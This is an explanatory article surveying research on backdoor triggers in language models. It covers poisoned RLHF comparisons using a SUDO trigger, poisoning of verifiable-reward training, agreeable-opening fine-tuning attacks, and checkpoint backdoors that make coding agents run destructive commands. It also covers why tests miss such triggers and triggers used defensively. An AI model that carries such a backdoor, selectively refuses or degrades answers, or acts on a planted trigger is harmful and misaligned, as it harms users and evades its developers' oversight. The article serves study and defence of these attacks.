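# Backdoor triggers in language models: how a phrase or pattern can switch off safety training

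## What a backdoor trigger is and what it can change

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour, trained into the model, that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a date, a topic, a writing style or a language. Without it, the model behaves normally. Backdoors usually get in through data poisoning, in which someone adds chosen examples to a model's training data to change what the model learns. In chat models, most of the concern is about safety training, the fine-tuning and feedback that teach a model to refuse harmful requests and behave well. Anyone who knows the trigger can use it to cancel the effects of that training. A trigger can also make the model refuse harmless requests or answer them poorly.

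Backdoor triggers are older than chatbots. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign classifier that classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. The classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary signs. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) made a face-recognition system identify different people as one chosen person when they wore a certain pair of reading glasses, while another pair had no effect.

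### How a chat model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a chat model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. Developers don't have to label the data because the text itself supplies the correct answer, and much of that text comes from the public web. The result is a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers who use language models, explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to continue rather than something to carry out.

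Fine-tuning changes that by continuing to train the model, still by next-token prediction, on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, needed roughly 13,000 such examples, while current systems often use millions, many written by other models.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then teaches the model which of two passable answers people would prefer. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes the standard version. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score the preferred answer higher. The chat model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure shifts the chat model towards high-scoring answers. Newer recipes often drop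 the learned reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes two: direct preference optimisation, which trains directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule checks whether the answer is right.

People without a large computing budget can also train a backdoor into an adapter and share it with others. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without retraining the whole model.

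Models learn to refuse in the later stages of training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured this on OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose with preference optimisation, and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. The stages differ in both data and method, so nobody can attribute the drop to a single factor, but the changes between stages show that the model learned to refuse through training.

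A language model can learn to refuse harmful requests from a few hundred examples. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned several base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and only 256 safety examples. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, then complied with 2% of the harmful requests in a standard test. It also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, and complied with only 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. When Kim and Kim removed the stock apology from the training answers but kept the explanation of why the request was bad, compliance with the harmless questions rose to 71%, with hardly any loss of safety. So the model's refusals depended partly on wording and only partly on what the user wanted. If a few hundred examples can accidentally teach a model to refuse when it sees the words "blow up", an attacker can choose examples that teach it to comply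 when it sees some other word.

A model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is separate from the filters that companies add around the model. Anthropic (2026), for example, runs automated filters on its Claude models to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also tests the models without such extra protection, and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests on its own. A backdoor acts on the trained tendency, so an outside filter would still be there for the subjects it covers.

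### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example. A model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. But in a fraction of the training examples, the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with the user, right or wrong. After training, if a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model answers Lima, unless the question begins with the phrase, in which case it answers Quito.

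A tester who does not know the phrase would have to guess it. The model in this example has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and splits the phrase into four of them, so there are about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible four-token sequences to try. No test set is close to that large, and adding more ordinary questions doesn't help because they do not contain "Quartz ledger:".

A buyer who looks only at a model's benchmark scores may also have no reason to suspect a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned a model with 6.9 billion parameters so that it would switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, then ran it on eight standard benchmarks. No score moved by more than one percentage point. They had given the model some further clean training before the test, which weakens this sort of backdoor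 without removing it, so the comparison slightly favors the attacker.

Some triggers are patterns or topics rather than fixed strings. Souly and colleagues list earlier work that used punctuation, sentence structure, writing style, and references to events after the model's release as triggers. A semantic trigger is defined by what the input is about, so any wording of the topic can activate it. This makes it harder to filter out of a prompt, because there is no single string to look for.

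The definition of a backdoor does not require an attacker, although most of this literature assumes one. A developer's own data can tie a behaviour to a topic or a language without anyone intending it.

### Backdoors and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request. It can look just like a backdoor trigger, since both are odd pieces of text followed by an answer that the model should have refused. Rando and Tramèr distinguish the two by where the weakness came from. People find jailbreaks at test time, by hand or by automated search, in models whose training data nobody altered. A backdoor attack changes the training data first, and the trigger works because of that change. Gu and colleagues had earlier made much the same distinction for image models, between bugs in models nobody had tampered with and behaviour that somebody put there.

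A jailbreak has to be discovered, but anybody can discover it, and one that works on an open model sometimes works on a closed one too. The person who plants a trigger already knows it, and it has no effect on a model that wasn't trained on the poisoned data. For example, the trigger had no effect on the reward models that Rando and Tramèr trained on clean data. If a clean version of the same model exists, running the suspicious string on both versions can help tell a trigger from a jailbreak, because a trigger should work only on the poisoned version, while a jailbreak will often work on both. Outsiders seldom have a clean version.

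### Three effects, and who sets them off

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, trained backdoors with a wide range of effects into the same few models, from harmful compliance to bad advice for users in one country. The three effects that matter most for safety training are complying with harmful requests, refusing selectively, and giving worse answers. They differ in who knows the trigger and whom they harm. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfGuard*, similarly sort backdoors into those an attacker sets off and those a user sets off.

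An attacker can use a backdoor to make the model comply with harmful requests. The attacker types a secret word, which was SUDO in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, and gets an answer that the model would refuse to give anyone else. Ordinary users never encounter the trigger, so they notice nothing. Wang and colleagues identify the victim as the model's provider, which can be harmed by damage to its reputation or by an AI agent that takes harmful actions. The people against whom the attacker uses the answer are also victims.

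In selective refusal, the model turns down harmless requests, but only when they concern a particular topic or group, or come from that group. The user who sets off the trigger is the one denied help, and unlike whoever planted the backdoor, doesn't know what the trigger is. It may be a common word or the user's own language. Wang and colleagues described triggers of this kind for propaganda, using a politician's name as their example, but the same arrangement works for refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues also built an inverted case, in which the trigger is a password that restores normal help and the model refuses everyone without it.

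Degraded helpfulness means that the model answers, but less well than it can. (Sandbagging is the related term for deliberately performing below one's ability, usually on a test.) The user again sets off the trigger unknowingly and bears the harm, but there is no refusal to alert them. One severe example is a backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, in which the trigger is the user's country. A parent in Singapore whose child has swallowed a cleaning product gets calm, confident and dangerous advice. Souly and colleagues point out, without testing it, that a trigger could also be a habit of sentence structure common to one socio-economic group. Members of that group could not avoid the trigger by leaving out a particular word.

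The choice of trigger also depends on the effect the attacker wants. A backdoor that only the attacker can use needs a string that nobody will type by chance. To target a group of people, the attacker needs a signal that they produce all the time, so it will also appear in ordinary tests. If one prompt in 200 contains the signal, a test of 1,000 prompts will include about five. If the model refuses all five, the overall refusal rate rises by about half a percentage point, and testers won't notice the effect unless they compare prompts with and without the signal.

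### The training objective and three measures

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that is large when the model gives a low probability to the answer in the training data. To plant a backdoor, training has to lower two losses at once. One is the loss on clean examples, which keeps the model normal when the trigger is absent. The other is the loss on triggered examples, whose answers show the unwanted behaviour. In the form that Mahmoud and colleagues use, with θ for the model's weights:

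$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{triggered}}(\theta)$$

The factor λ sets the weight of the triggered examples. With λ at zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. Without the clean term, the unwanted behaviour could spread to every input, where the owner would notice it. Wang and colleagues write the same sum without λ, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1.

An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to someone else's training data cannot set λ directly. Instead, the poisoning rate *p*, the share of training examples that are poisoned, determines λ. If training weights all examples equally, the average loss is (1 − *p*) times the clean term plus *p* times the triggered term. Up to a constant factor, this is the formula above with λ = *p*/(1 − *p*), so a poisoning rate of 1% gives a λ of about 0.01.

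Poisoned examples can change a model's behaviour despite their small share of the training loss because, with a rare trigger, fitting them hardly conflicts with fitting the clean examples. No clean example contains the phrase, so the model can lower the loss on both sets by learning to behave differently when the phrase is present. Gu and colleagues observed that recognising some property of an input and treating such inputs specially is within the intended use of a neural network. A common word is harder to use as a trigger because clean examples that contain it train the model to keep its normal behaviour.

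Three measures describe a backdoor's effect. Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoor behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs with a similar but wrong trigger. The counts below are invented and describe a model that should refuse every request in the test.

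| Harmful requests | Number | Complied | Refused | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 200 | 188 | 12 | Attack success rate: 188/200 = 94% |
| Without a trigger | 500 | 10 | 490 | Clean accuracy: 490/500 = 98% |
| With a similar but wrong trigger | 200 | 30 | 170 | Near-trigger accuracy: 170/200 = 85% |

An attacker wants all three to be high. This model complies with 2% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so the trigger accounts for 92 of the 94 percentage points. The 85% means that strings similar to the trigger set off the backdoor 15% of the time, so a tester can find it without hitting on the exact trigger. Souly and colleagues saw near-trigger accuracy dip just after poisoning and recover quickly with further clean training, which makes a backdoor planted early in pretraining harder to find.

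All three measures depend on a yes-or-no judgement of each answer. Refusals are easy to judge this way. To judge harmful compliance, Mahmoud and colleagues used a second model trained to recognise unsafe text, so that model's mistakes affect the score. There is no natural yes-or-no test for an answer that is merely worse, so the experimenter has to grade its quality and compare it with the same model's answers without the trigger.

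## Experiments that plant a trigger during fine-tuning and human feedback

### A dishonest annotator

RLHF relies on people to compare a model's answers, and in 2023 Rando and Tramèr described how a dishonest annotator could exploit this. The attacker writes prompts that request something harmful and ends each with the word SUDO. When asked to choose the more harmless of two answers, the attacker picks the more harmful one. The prompts raise no suspicion because developers want harmful requests in this data to teach the model to refuse them.

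Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack instead of hiring annotators. They took a public set of human comparisons that Anthropic had collected, added SUDO to some of the prompts, and swapped those prompts' preferred and rejected answers. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the altered data.

The attacker wants a reward model that satisfies two inequalities at once. With *r*(*p*, *x*) for the score that the reward model gives to answer *x* to prompt *p*, they are:

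$$r(p,\ x_{\text{harmless}}) > r(p,\ x_{\text{harmful}})$$

$$r(p + \text{trigger},\ x_{\text{harmless}}) < r(p + \text{trigger},\ x_{\text{harmful}})$$

The first describes any properly trained reward model. The second reverses the preference when the trigger is in the prompt. Training can produce both because of how a reward model learns. For each comparison, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(p, x_{\text{chosen}}) - r(p, x_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

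where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. It takes no account of why the annotator chose that answer, so a swapped comparison pushes the scores just as hard as an honest one.

The table gives the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the harmless answer higher.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
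|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from about 75% to 44%, averaged over the two model sizes. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward model already preferred the harmful answer more often than not. The smaller model ended up at 27%, which is what a model with 73% accuracy would score if all its preferences were reversed. By a poisoning rate of 5%, the reversal was nearly complete and further poisoning could add little. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed at any rate, so a developer who checked the reward model on ordinary comparisons would have found nothing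 wrong.

Rando and Tramèr tried six other triggers, from a single dollar sign to a long made-up word, and all worked about equally well. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations gave the attacker little advantage over poisoning randomly chosen ones.

### From the reward model to the chat model

The backdoor was much harder to get into the chat model itself. Rando and Tramèr ran the reinforcement learning stage with the poisoned reward models and tested the resulting models on 224 prompts, with and without SUDO. A clean reward model scored the answers for harmfulness. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned, and it was stronger at 10%. The 7B and 13B models were about equally vulnerable.

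In the first stage, the attacker writes the prompt and decides which of two existing answers is labelled as better. In reinforcement learning, the chat model writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can neither supply a harmful answer nor label one. A chat model that starts out mostly harmless will seldom write the answers that the poisoned reward model scores highly, and it can't be rewarded for answers it never writes. More poisoned prompts give the model more chances to write such an answer, and they also strengthen the reward model's reversed preference. Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason, which is that annotators often disagree, so RLHF already has to cope with a good deal of mislabelled data.

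The attack also needs the triggered prompts to appear again during reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages, as Anthropic had suggested in its description of the method. A developer who used new prompts in the second stage would never reward the chat model for responses to prompts containing the trigger.

Running the reinforcement learning over the data twice brought the required poisoning rate down to 3%, although the backdoor was then weaker than at 5%. Poisoning only conversations about murder also brought the rate down to 3%, and the resulting backdoor worked well on that subject but did not spread far beyond it.

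When the full attack succeeded, SUDO worked on requests and topics absent from the poisoned data. Rando and Tramèr suspected that reinforcement learning was responsible, so they trained 7B models on the same poisoned data, at rates of 5% and 10%, with supervised fine-tuning alone. The trigger did not carry over to new requests. They concluded that the backdoor spread to new requests because reinforcement learning generalises well. This may be because supervised fine-tuning gives the model particular answers to copy, while a reward model can score any answer to any prompt. The poisoned reward model can therefore apply the reversed preference to whatever the chat model writes, and the chat model may learn that more harmful answers score higher when SUDO is present, whatever the request. Honest developers use RLHF for the same ability to generalise, since they want safe behaviour to spread from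 a limited number of examples.

These chat models were weak by later standards. Both unpoisoned models replied "Sorry, what?" when asked whether to run over a person who won't move from in front of the car. At a 10% poisoning rate, both models answered with three dots, but when SUDO was added to the question, the 7B model recommended running the person over. So harmless behaviour without the trigger sometimes meant giving no answer. Rando and Tramèr also had to use comparisons of answers written by other models, and they assumed that nobody checked the annotators' work. They thought a 5% poisoning rate would probably be impractical for a real attacker and concluded that RLHF was surprisingly robust.

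### Rewards that come from a fixed rule

That conclusion applied to training with a learned reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a fixed rule scores the model's outputs, so an attacker has no reward model to corrupt. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) still planted a backdoor by adding prompts to the training set, without changing the rule.

The reward rule scores only the final answer. Guo and colleagues' poisoned prompts combine a harmful request with an ordinary problem whose answer can be checked, so that a model that refuses the request never gets to the problem. Refusing therefore earns nothing, while complying can earn the full reward.

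The attacker still cannot write the harmful answer, which was the main obstacle in Rando and Tramèr's second stage. But this kind of training has the model try each problem several times, and it compares the attempts with each other. If attempt *i* earns reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, the training procedure adjusts the model in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are over all attempts at the same prompt. Guo and colleagues used eight attempts. Suppose that the model refuses seven times and complies once, solving the problem on that occasion. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so *A* is about 2.6 for the harmful answer and −0.4 for each refusal. A single lapse gets a strong push. Five passes over the data give the model 40 attempts at each poisoned prompt, and Guo and colleagues had found that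 safety-trained models do produce harmful answers now and then if one samples them often enough.

Guo and colleagues tested five models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral with 7 billion and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They trained each model on 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary problems in mathematics, science or programming, plus 200 poisoned prompts. They report a poisoning rate under 2%, but by their counts it ranges from 1.5% for science to 2.4% for mathematics.

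The paper reports that the trigger reduces safety performance by 73% on average. In the main results, the attack success rate rose from 9–25% before training to about 60–76% after it, an average increase of 55 percentage points. Within the Qwen family, the attack succeeded slightly less often on larger models. After mathematics training, the rate was 74% for the 3B model, 67% for the 7B model and 64% for the 14B model.

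The poisoned models still learned the subject they were fine-tuned on. Llama 3's mathematics score rose from 32.2 to 38.1 with poisoned data and to 37.9 with clean data. On harmful requests without the trigger, the poisoned models' safety scores were within 0.6 points of those of models trained on clean data. Fine-tuning on clean data had a larger effect, lowering Llama 3's safety score from 27.6 to 22.6 in the mathematics runs. A developer who noticed a small drop in safety would therefore have good reason to blame ordinary fine-tuning.

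The trigger here is a passage of instructions, much longer than a code word, and it resembles a jailbreak prompt, so it could have worked on any model. Guo and colleagues tested this by giving the same passage to models trained only on clean data. Those models complied between 11% and 26% of the time, about as often as before training, so most of the effect came from training on the poisoned prompts.

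The models, triggers and measures of harm all differ, so the gap between 200 prompts and 2,100 comparisons does not show that the newer method is ten times easier to attack. But the results still weaken the idea that reinforcement learning protects a model because the attacker cannot choose its answers. When the reward rule is fixed and public, the attacker can work out in advance which answers will earn a reward.

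### An agreeable opening

All the attacks so far rewarded harmful answers somewhere in training. In *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) instead used harmless questions containing the trigger, paired with helpful, harmless answers that all began with the same sort of agreeable phrase. The model learned to begin that way whenever the trigger appeared. When a harmful request contained the trigger, the model began agreeably and then usually answered.

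In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned four safety-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, InternLM 3 and GLM 4), using adapters and 500 examples, 50 of them poisoned. With GPT-4o as judge, the attack success rate was 79% for both Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Without the trigger, Llama 3 complied with 12% of harmful requests and Qwen 2.5 with 2.5%, compared with 4% and 3% after clean fine-tuning. Screening the training data for harmful content did not stop the attack.

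Kong and colleagues also tested five older methods that pair the trigger with openly harmful answers. On Llama 3, these methods succeeded 64% to 75% of the time with the trigger, but the models complied about as often without it, at 66% to 73%. Including fifty harmful answers among 500 examples had removed most of the safety training. By the measures in the previous section, the attack success rate was high but clean accuracy was very poor, which the developer would notice at once. The harmless examples, by contrast, left refusals mostly intact when the trigger was absent, so the backdoor was harder to detect.

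The result says something about how models refuse. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x,\ y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Safety training can make a harmful answer unlikely by lowering any of these factors. If it lowered all of them, a model that had already written an agreeable opening would still be unlikely to continue with the harmful part. The experiment suggests that it mostly lowers the first few. Once the opening is in place, the likeliest continuation is the one that pretraining favours, and in ordinary text a sentence that promises instructions usually comes before the instructions. Researchers call this shallow alignment. Kim and Kim's finding that a stock apology carried part of the refusal points the same way. (A later section looks at the signals inside the model that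 go with refusing.)

When Kong and colleagues trained the model to open with only "Sure", it usually wrote the word and then refused anyway. To get it to comply, they needed a longer opening that already set the form of the answer. So these models kept some ability to refuse after the first word, but lost most of it after about a sentence.

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, had more success with the single word. They attached the trigger to harmful requests, where Kong and colleagues had used harmless questions, and made "Sure" the entire answer. They also included harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal. Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters then continued past "Sure" into harmful answers, with success rates up to about 80%, about five times the rate without the trigger. Tan and colleagues report a rate of about 10% for "Sure" with harmless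 questions, as in Kong and colleagues' test. Their own models presumably did so more often because they were trained to agree to harmful requests in particular.

After the same training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size is not public, instead wrote "Sure" and stopped. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger safety training, which keeps agreeing to a request separate from producing the content. It could also mean that GPT-3.5 learned the example more exactly, since the training answer was only that one word. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

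Kong and colleagues chose their trigger by an automated search for text that already inclines models to agree, because triggers written by hand gave poorer results. Their trigger is therefore partly a jailbreak in the sense of the previous section. The main results don't include the same text's success rate on a model with clean fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the poisoned examples added. Tan and colleagues used ordinary single words, so their results are better evidence that training on an agreeable opening can be enough by itself, at least for the Llama models.

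These studies also limit Rando and Tramèr's claim about supervised fine-tuning, which failed to spread the trigger to new requests in their experiment. Kong and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and their trigger worked on harmful requests even though the poisoned data contained none. The results likely differ in part because Rando and Tramèr started with pretrained models and trained them to refuse and to obey SUDO in the same process, whereas the later experiments started with models that had finished their safety training. Such a model would need to learn only when to begin with agreement, and could then use its existing abilities to complete the answer.

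### Using a trigger to keep refusals on

A developer can use the same method to protect safety training. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model by uploading examples, and a customer can use this to remove the refusals. Earlier research found that ten harmful examples were enough to do this to a GPT model from OpenAI, at a cost of less than $0.20. The company can counter this by mixing in examples of refusals, but it needs a lot of them.

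*BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) proposed putting a secret prompt in front of those safety examples. The company mixes these examples into the customer's data and, after training, puts the same prompt in front of everything users send. The prompt is a trigger that makes the model refuse harmful requests. It consisted of 150 random tokens so that customers could not guess it and train against it.

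The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The customer's data consisted of 100 harmful examples, and the company had 11 safety examples to add. The table gives the share of harmful questions that the models answered without a refusal phrase.

| Condition | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the customer's fine-tuning | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| After it, with no defence | 94.9% | 75.6% |
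| With 11 plain safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| With 11 safety examples and the secret prompt | 3.6% | 14.9% |

Counting refusal phrases is a crude test, but GPT-4 also rated how harmful the answers were from 1 to 5, and its ratings give the same ranking. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average rating was 4.55 with the plain examples and 1.73 with the secret prompt.

The 11 examples are the same in both cases apart from the prefix, so the prefix accounts for the difference. Without it, the model gets 100 examples of compliance and 11 of refusal for the same kind of input, so the two sets conflict. With it, the model can fit both sets by learning to refuse only when the prefix is present, just as it can with an attacker's rare trigger. Wang, Li and colleagues add that the customer's harmful examples may strengthen the defence, because they show the model what to do when the prefix is absent.

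The secret prompt did little further harm to general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 82.5% to 69.8% after the harmful fine-tuning and was 69.2% with the defence. Wang, Li and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into data for two realistic tasks, summarising dialogues and writing database queries. The defence again reduced harmful answers without making the model worse at the task.

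The method works only while the company controls the input. Anyone who could run the customer's model without the secret prompt would presumably get a model that complies with harmful requests. So it suits models that people use through a company's servers, and would do little for a model whose weights are public.

Both of these models date from 2023, but work on the idea has continued. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such uses and ran it on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma 2-9B and Llama 2-13B. The benchmark covers four uses of a trigger in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation. One trigger switches on a stricter safety mode, one sets a style, one makes the model identify its maker, and one unlocks answers for authorised users. Li and colleagues report that the triggers worked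 reliably, resisted tampering and left ordinary performance intact.

Li and colleagues define a model with a beneficial trigger as one that shows the wanted behaviour when a test finds the trigger in the input, and otherwise answers as the original model would. This definition would also fit Rando and Tramèr's SUDO model, with harmful compliance as the wanted behaviour. Li and colleagues accept this and argue that the difference lies in intent and governance. They want beneficial triggers to be open and meaningful, whereas an attacker's would be hidden. That requirement conflicts with *BackdoorAlign*, which depends on secrecy, and with access control, where anyone who learns the trigger gets the privileged answers. In their medical example, a user without the trigger gets a disclaimer and a referral. Mahmoud and colleagues built a similar but malicious backdoor, in which a password restores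 normal help.

### Who could plant a trigger

The attack would be hardest for an annotator, because one person would have to supply about 2,100 of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in Rando and Tramèr's data, or find accomplices. But the procedure used to collect that data let the same annotator write a prompt and rank the answers to it, and the attack would be harder if a second person did the ranking. Rando and Tramèr were more worried about developers who train on ratings from a public chat service, since millions of unvetted users would then be annotators.

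Someone who supplies a dataset needs much less. Guo and colleagues' experiments took 200 prompts, and Kong and colleagues' took 50 examples. Tan and colleagues name annotators, contractors and dataset providers as likely attackers. All of them depend on a developer to use the data, and they cannot control the training.

Someone who publishes a model checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights that others can download, has none of these problems. In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers treated poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as two forms of supply chain attack on coding agents, models that read files and run commands on a user's computer. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that either can let an attacker run code on the victim's machine.

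*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives measurements for an attack by a checkpoint publisher, who fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as an improved coding model and then has no further control over it. The trigger is in a file or other material that an agent using the model reads during a normal task, not in a chat message. It makes the agent run a command that, for example, deletes the user's work or opens the computer to outsiders.

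Syros and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. On tasks like those in the training data, the backdoor worked at least 86% of the time at the two highest poisoning levels. It was much harder to make it work in unfamiliar code, where it never succeeded when the poisoned examples numbered up to 10% of the clean ones. At 25%, the average success rate there was between 33% and 63%, depending on the model and the command, and at 50% it was between 84% and 95%. Because they also added a matched clean example for every poisoned one, the 50% level amounts to a quarter of the whole training set. A dataset's publisher could supply that much, though an outside contributor hardly could.

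The fine-tuning made the models worse at programming, and a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks repaired some of the damage without weakening the backdoor. On TerminalBench-Lite, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, the 4B model's score fell from 31.0 to 24.1 after fine-tuning and rose to 35.6 after reinforcement learning, so a user who went by that benchmark would have had reason to choose the backdoored model over the original. The 9B model ended at 36.5, below its original 40.9.

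The backdoor worked less often outside the software used to produce the training examples, and a publisher cannot know which software the victim will use. In Claude Code, which produced those examples, the backdoor worked in 97% of trials for the 4B model and 91% for the 9B model. In OpenAI's Codex, which offers the model a different set of tools, the rates were 37% and 63%. The backdoored models mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning before they acted on it, so someone monitoring that reasoning could have noticed. Models trained without such remarks almost never ran the command in unfamiliar code.

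A malware scan won't find this kind of backdoor because, as Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) puts it, the model has learned a conditional instruction, and the file contains no malicious code. A publisher may not need to train the model to plant one. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a method that changes the weights directly. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to make a capable agent model carry out a short hidden command, although frontier AI agents that examined the weights could identify the abnormal edits.

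## How much poisoned data is needed, and whether the trigger survives later training

An attacker who publishes a checkpoint can use as much poisoned data as the backdoor requires, but one who can only post text on the web has to hope that a developer collects it for pretraining. The second attack works only if the collected text is enough to plant a trigger and the trigger still works after the developer fine-tunes the model.

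### A number or a share

Before 2025, researchers usually stated the amount of poison as a share of the training data, as Rando and Tramèr did with their 5% of comparisons. If an attack's success depends on that share, larger models are harder to attack, because developers train them on more text. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, an attacker would need to get 260 million tokens into a dataset of 260 billion.

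Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the model and its dataset grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. For each combination, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data and trained each version with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

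The trigger in these experiments made the model write gibberish. To detect it, Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of *T* tokens *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>T</sub>*, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 100 means the tokens had a typical probability of 1%. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger, and found that the text was visibly damaged when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

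The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The amount of clean text made little difference, even though the 13B model had processed more than 20 times as much of it as the 600M model. Halving or doubling the dataset for a model of the same size also had little effect.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600M model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the 13B model. An attacker who believed that the share had to stay at 0.1% would have prepared over 600 times as much text as the larger model required.

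In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data directly. They used Pythia, the 6.9-billion-parameter model that they taught to switch from English to German, and continued its pretraining from the halfway point with poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. At every rate, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed so far. The amount of earlier clean training also mattered little. Four batches of purely poisoned data were enough for a high success rate, whether they started from an early, middle or nearly final copy of Pythia.

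The number of poisoned examples needed was only roughly constant. It rose when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack's success depends on how many separate updates use poisoned data.

A fixed number of poisoned documents makes sense if clean text hardly conflicts with a rare trigger, because adding more clean text then doesn't undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents. However, the largest dataset in the experiment had 260 billion tokens, and developers now pretrain on trillions, so applying the result to current commercial models requires extrapolation.

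### From gibberish to harmful answers

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A base model has not learned to refuse, so it will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger. To test whether a trigger unlocks harmful answers, an experimenter has to finish pretraining the model and then safety-train it, which would have been too expensive for 72 models. The figure of 250 documents is therefore not an estimate of what it takes to switch off safety training. Gibberish is also easy to learn, since the model doesn't have to understand the request or write a sensible reply.

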